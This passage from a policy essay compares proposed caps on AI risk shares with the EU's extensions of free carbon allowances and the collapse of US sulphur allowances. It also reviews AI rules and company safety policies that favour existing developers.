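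An American newcomer could also start from an open-weight model, Chinese or otherwise, and be only months behind the frontier without having paid for the training. It would need a share of the risk budget to build anything much more dangerous than that model. If the baseline were frozen and no shares were reserved for newcomers, it would have to buy its share from the companies it was trying to overtake.

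## Whether free shares buy agreement and can be withdrawn later

A government could answer many of the objections to free shares by promising that they would be temporary. It would give the leading developers free shares to get a cap through the legislature, then start charging for them once the system was running. The EU has been trying to do this with carbon allowances since 2013. It has succeeded with most power companies, but heavy industry still gets most of its allowances free and is close to securing an extension.

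### Power companies lost theirs first

From 2013, power companies in most EU countries had to buy every allowance they used to generate electricity. Some poorer member states could keep giving their generators a shrinking number of free allowances. That exemption was due to end by 2020, but in 2018 the EU let those countries extend it into the next decade.

Power companies lost their free allowances before other industries did, even though they had received the most, so owning a valuable asset was not enough to protect it. Their windfalls were public knowledge by then, and they couldn't credibly threaten to move their power stations abroad. Their customers had little reason to support them, since electricity prices already included the value of the free allowances.

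### Why industry kept its allowances

Heavy industry could still point to foreign competitors who paid nothing for carbon. Since 2013 it has received free allowances based on benchmarks, and sectors on the EU's carbon-leakage list, which might move production abroad, get the full benchmark amount. Other sectors got 80% of it in 2013, falling to 30% by 2020, but most industrial emissions come from sectors on the list. Free allowances will still cover about 75% of industry's emissions on average, according to Commission figures reported in Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune noi valori de referință pentru piața carbonului*.

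The EU planned to end free allocation by charging importers under its carbon border adjustment mechanism. Importers of steel, cement and a few other goods pay for the carbon that foreign producers emitted in making them, so European producers no longer need free allowances to compete at home. Under current law, free allowances for these goods fall slowly from 2026 and reach zero in 2034.

Industry won concessions in that deal too. The charge doesn't help a European steelmaker selling in Brazil, so the negotiators set aside about €3.5 billion to help exporters. Agence Europe reported that they also told the Commission to study the risk of production moving abroad and to propose any necessary changes before the charge began.

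### The end date moves

On 17 July 2026 the Commission proposed moving the end date to 2038. The table shows the share of free allocation that producers covered by the border charge would keep, based on figures from EUROMETAL's *Proposed CBAM factor relaxation maintains import risk*.

| Year | Current law | July 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 2028 | 90% | 91.5% |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 59% |
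| 2032 | 26.5% | 37.5% |
| 2034 | 0 | 15% |
| 2037 | 0 | 15% |
| 2038 | 0 | 0 |

Under the formula, producers get back 15% of the free allowances they have lost to the phase-out. In 2028 they will have lost 10%, so they get back 1.5% of their original entitlement. From 2034 they will have lost all of them, so they get back 15%. A steelworks entitled to 800,000 free allowances a year before the phase-out would receive 120,000 in 2034 instead of none. An allowance cost about €79 on the day of the proposal, according to S&P Global, and at that price the 120,000 would be worth about €9.5 million a year.

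The timing is discouraging for anyone who hopes to withdraw free shares later. The Commission proposed softening the schedule in its first year, when producers had lost only 2.5% of their free allowances and most of the cuts were still to come after 2028. Austria had already asked for nearly the same change, with a flatter phase-out from 2028 and free allowances beyond 2034 (Council of the EU, 2025).

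The EU also softened the cuts due under its benchmarks. The Commission resets these every five years, so free allowances should shrink as the cleanest plants improve. Those plants had improved a good deal, and the new values for 2026–30 threatened to cut allocations. In May the Commission kept counting emissions from electricity use in 14 of the benchmarks, which it expected to be worth about €4 billion to industry, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU emissions trading system updates to reward most efficient industrial firms* (2026). In June the member states approved the new values in exchange for a promise of another proposal, as Carbon Pulse's *EU states back updated free allocation benchmarks* (2026) reports. That proposal offered about 88 million more free allowances to plants whose allocation depends on the heat or fuel they use. A European Parliament summary attributes this to "concerns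 expressed by certain industrial sectors".

The Parliament backed an increase in free allowances on 22 October by 474 votes to 82, with 28 abstentions. Votemap's *Free emission allowances for industry 2026–2030* lists support from the centre-left to the far right, with the Greens overwhelmingly against. In November governments and the Parliament provisionally agreed on about 121 million allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*. They are worth about €9.6 billion at July's price.

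The larger reform is unfinished, so 2034 is still the legal end date. ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) gives the end of March 2027 as the target for an agreement. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reports that a compromise text leaked in mid-November contained further protection for industry, and that environmental groups warned its concessions on free allowances could undermine the EU's 2040 climate goal.

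### Free allowances with conditions

In return for the extra years, the Commission wants companies to meet conditions. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, said that free allocation "does not mean free cash". From 2031 a company would get 80% of its free allowances once officials approved its plan for investing in cleaner production, and the other 20% only after showing that its emissions had fallen. According to Linklaters' *EU ETS Commission publishes proposal for the revised emissions trading system*, companies would have to invest as much as their free allowances were worth. A company that moved production out of the EU would have to give allowances back.

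This would make free allowances somewhat more like an auction, because companies would have to spend the allowances' value. But they would spend it on their own factories, and some would count investments they had already planned.

A government could put the same conditions on risk shares. Developer X, with a share of 0.04% a year, would get 0.032% when it submitted a credible safety plan and the other 0.008% once it had carried out the plan. Inspectors could check whether X had spent the money and installed the safeguards, but would find it much harder to check whether its risk had fallen, the equivalent of the EU's second condition.

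### Did the free allowances buy anything?

The EU adopted its emissions trading scheme in 2003 with free allowances. No one can know what would have happened without them, but other laws give some idea.

The American law of 1990 passed the Senate by 89 votes to 11 and the House by 401 to 21. Schmalensee and Stavins think that utilities and their customers' representatives would have strongly opposed an auction. But they note that environmental votes in those years were usually bipartisan, so the margins are weak evidence that free allowances won support. In 2009 the House passed a carbon trading bill by only 219 to 212, and the Senate gave up on its own version a year later. Opponents called the plan "cap-and-tax". Schmalensee and Stavins suggest that Barack Obama may have helped them when his first budget message included revenue from auctioning every allowance. Yet the House bill would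 have given most allowances away at first, so free allowances weren't enough to make it law.

The EU has also passed a law creating a second carbon market, in which governments will auction every allowance. It covers road transport, buildings and smaller industries, and is due to start in 2028. Some of the money will go to vulnerable households. On 15 July 2026 ten countries, including Italy and Poland, asked the Commission to reconsider this market, and it didn't. But Dwyer (2026) reports in *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that governments and the Parliament had agreed in June to release 40 million extra allowances if the price went above €45, twice as many as before. So a legislature can pass a cap without free shares if it spends some of the revenue on people who would otherwise object, though it is unclear whether the agreement will last once the market affects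 fuel bills.

It is harder to say whether free allowances strengthened industry's resistance. In March ten countries, again including Italy and Poland, wrote that the main carbon market was an "existential risk" for key industries, and Italy had earlier wanted to suspend it. High energy costs and foreign competition would explain much of this opposition however the allowances were allocated. A steelmaker that had been paying for all its allowances since 2013 might well have opposed the market more strongly. Spain, the Netherlands and five other countries urged the Commission to "resist gutting" the scheme.

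The free allowances gave objectors something specific to ask for. A minister who can't get the scheme abolished can still get a few more years of free allowances for the local steelworks. Such concessions could be a useful outlet for opposition if they changed only who pays and left the cap alone, as the ratchet mostly ensured in the sulphur programme. In July 2026 the Commission proposed loosening both the free allowances and the cap. The cap would shrink by 3.7% a year from 2031 and 1.7% a year from 2036, instead of the 4.4% a year in current law. WWF estimated that this would allow 2 billion extra tonnes of emissions, and a Green member of the Parliament put it at 1.4 billion. Hoekstra said the plan was still in line with the EU's target for 2040.

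AI developers would resemble the power companies if a cap covered all their serious rivals. They would probably already be including the value of their free shares in their prices, so a government could start selling the shares without raising prices much. If foreign or open-weight models stayed outside the cap, developers would be more like the steelmakers, and could argue that paying for shares would drive customers to those rivals. The EU's border charge on steel depends on customs officers being able to weigh a shipment and ask how much carbon was emitted in making it. A border charge on AI would require an estimate of the risk each foreign developer creates, but domestic inspectors would have no right to enter those companies.

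### How American allowances lost their value

From the start, Congress left owners who might lose allowances little hope of compensation. In the 1990 law, it defined an allowance as a "limited authorization" to emit that "does not constitute a property right", and stated that the law did not limit the government's power to end or restrict that authorization.

For ten years this made no difference, and prices were stable. By then doctors had good evidence that fine particles from sulphur dioxide kill people, and the George W. Bush administration wanted a much lower cap. The EPA couldn't tighten the original cap, so in 2005 it issued a separate rule requiring power plants in many eastern states to hand in three allowances per ton emitted instead of one.

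Owners gained from this at first. Suppose a utility had saved 3,000 allowances. Under the old rules they covered 3,000 tons, and at the EPA's 2004 auction price of $273 each they were worth about $820,000. Under the new rule they would cover only 1,000 tons, but at the 2005 auction price of $703 each they were worth $2.1 million. The market price rose above $1,200 that year, partly because hurricanes cut gas supplies and rail damage delayed low-sulphur coal.

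North Carolina, several other states and some utilities sued, and on 11 July 2008 a federal appeals court struck down the rule. The Clean Air Act requires each state to stop emissions that spoil the air in other states, and unlimited trading between states couldn't guarantee that. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. The EPA's replacement in 2011 gave each state its own cap and allowed little trading between them, so hardly anyone needed the old allowances. At the 2012 auction they sold for 56 cents. A utility's 50,000 saved allowances would have been worth $60 million at the 2005 peak and $28,000 in 2012.

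The public lost very little, because emissions had already fallen to 5.1 million tons by 2010, well below the cap of 8.95 million. Companies that had cut their emissions early and saved the allowances lost out, as did anyone who had bought them. Companies that had used up their free allowances every year lost nothing.

This record shows that a government can take back shares it gave away for free, but it is a poor model for doing so on purpose, because the EPA was not trying to make the allowances worthless. Schmalensee and Stavins worry that the collapse will make investors trust future pollution markets less. For AI, a clause like the 1990 one would let a government shrink the risk budget without paying the leading developers for shares they got for free, but it would also let the government wipe out shares that a newcomer had just bought. If developers expected that, a careful one would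 have less reason to keep its risk below its share and save the unused part.

### AI rules that already favour existing conduct

Some AI rules already treat existing models or existing risk more leniently. The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, until 2 August 2027 to take the steps needed to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. A company that released its first model a month after that date had to follow the rules straight away.

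Like grandfathering, this grace period rewards companies for having been there first. But it gives them time instead of a quantity, they can't sell it, and it has a fixed end. It also protects a product that loses value quickly. The best models have usually held the lead for weeks, so by August 2027 few customers are likely to want a frontier model from before August 2025. The Act is more generous to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of those already in use when the rules begin are exempt unless their makers change the design significantly. Much like new source review, this gives makers a reason to avoid major changes to old systems.

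The second example comes from AI companies' own safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviews the policies published by October 2025. Of thirteen companies and other organisations with such policies, at least six measured risk partly by comparison with what rivals had released.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy covered the case in which a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to act. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy. OpenAI's April 2025 policy set more conditions. OpenAI would have to confirm the rival's conduct rigorously,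 announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Google DeepMind wrote in September 2025 that it might relax its security recommendations for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

These clauses resemble grandfathering because they treat existing risk as a reason to permit more. But they have no cap, and the baseline can rise at any time. Suppose X, Y and Z have equally capable models and create risks of 0.04%, 0.035% and 0.025% a year, a total of 0.1%. Z then drops its safeguards, raising its risk to 0.08%. Under a shared budget, Z would be breaking the rules, and X and Y could not increase their risk. Under a clause like OpenAI's, X and Y could both let their risk rise to just below 0.08%, and the total would approach 0.24%. OpenAI's conditions do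 stop a company from becoming the riskiest, and the condition on overall risk ought to rule out an increase this large, but the company itself would judge whether it met that condition.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make this judgement well. A company can't easily see what safeguards a rival uses, and it gains from assuming that they are weak. Some harms also grow with the number of people exposed, so a second chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice adds to the harm done by the first. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers.

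Grandfathering favours the company that was active first, while a clause based on rivals' conduct favours a company that moves later, because it applies only after someone else has taken the risk.

The third example is the accord that President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, but according to its text the measures may later become law. Turning an industry's existing practice into a legal standard would resemble grandfathering, because the signatories would presumably comply already, while a newcomer would have to hire auditors and set up the same controls before it could compete.

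Like free allocation, the accord also puts consent first and leaves the stricter stage for later. European industry accepted a phase-out on those terms, then asked for changes before it had lost much. The companies that signed the accord haven't even been given a date for the stricter stage. But the accord doesn't limit risk or divide it into shares, so a newcomer could adopt the same controls without taking a share from anyone else.
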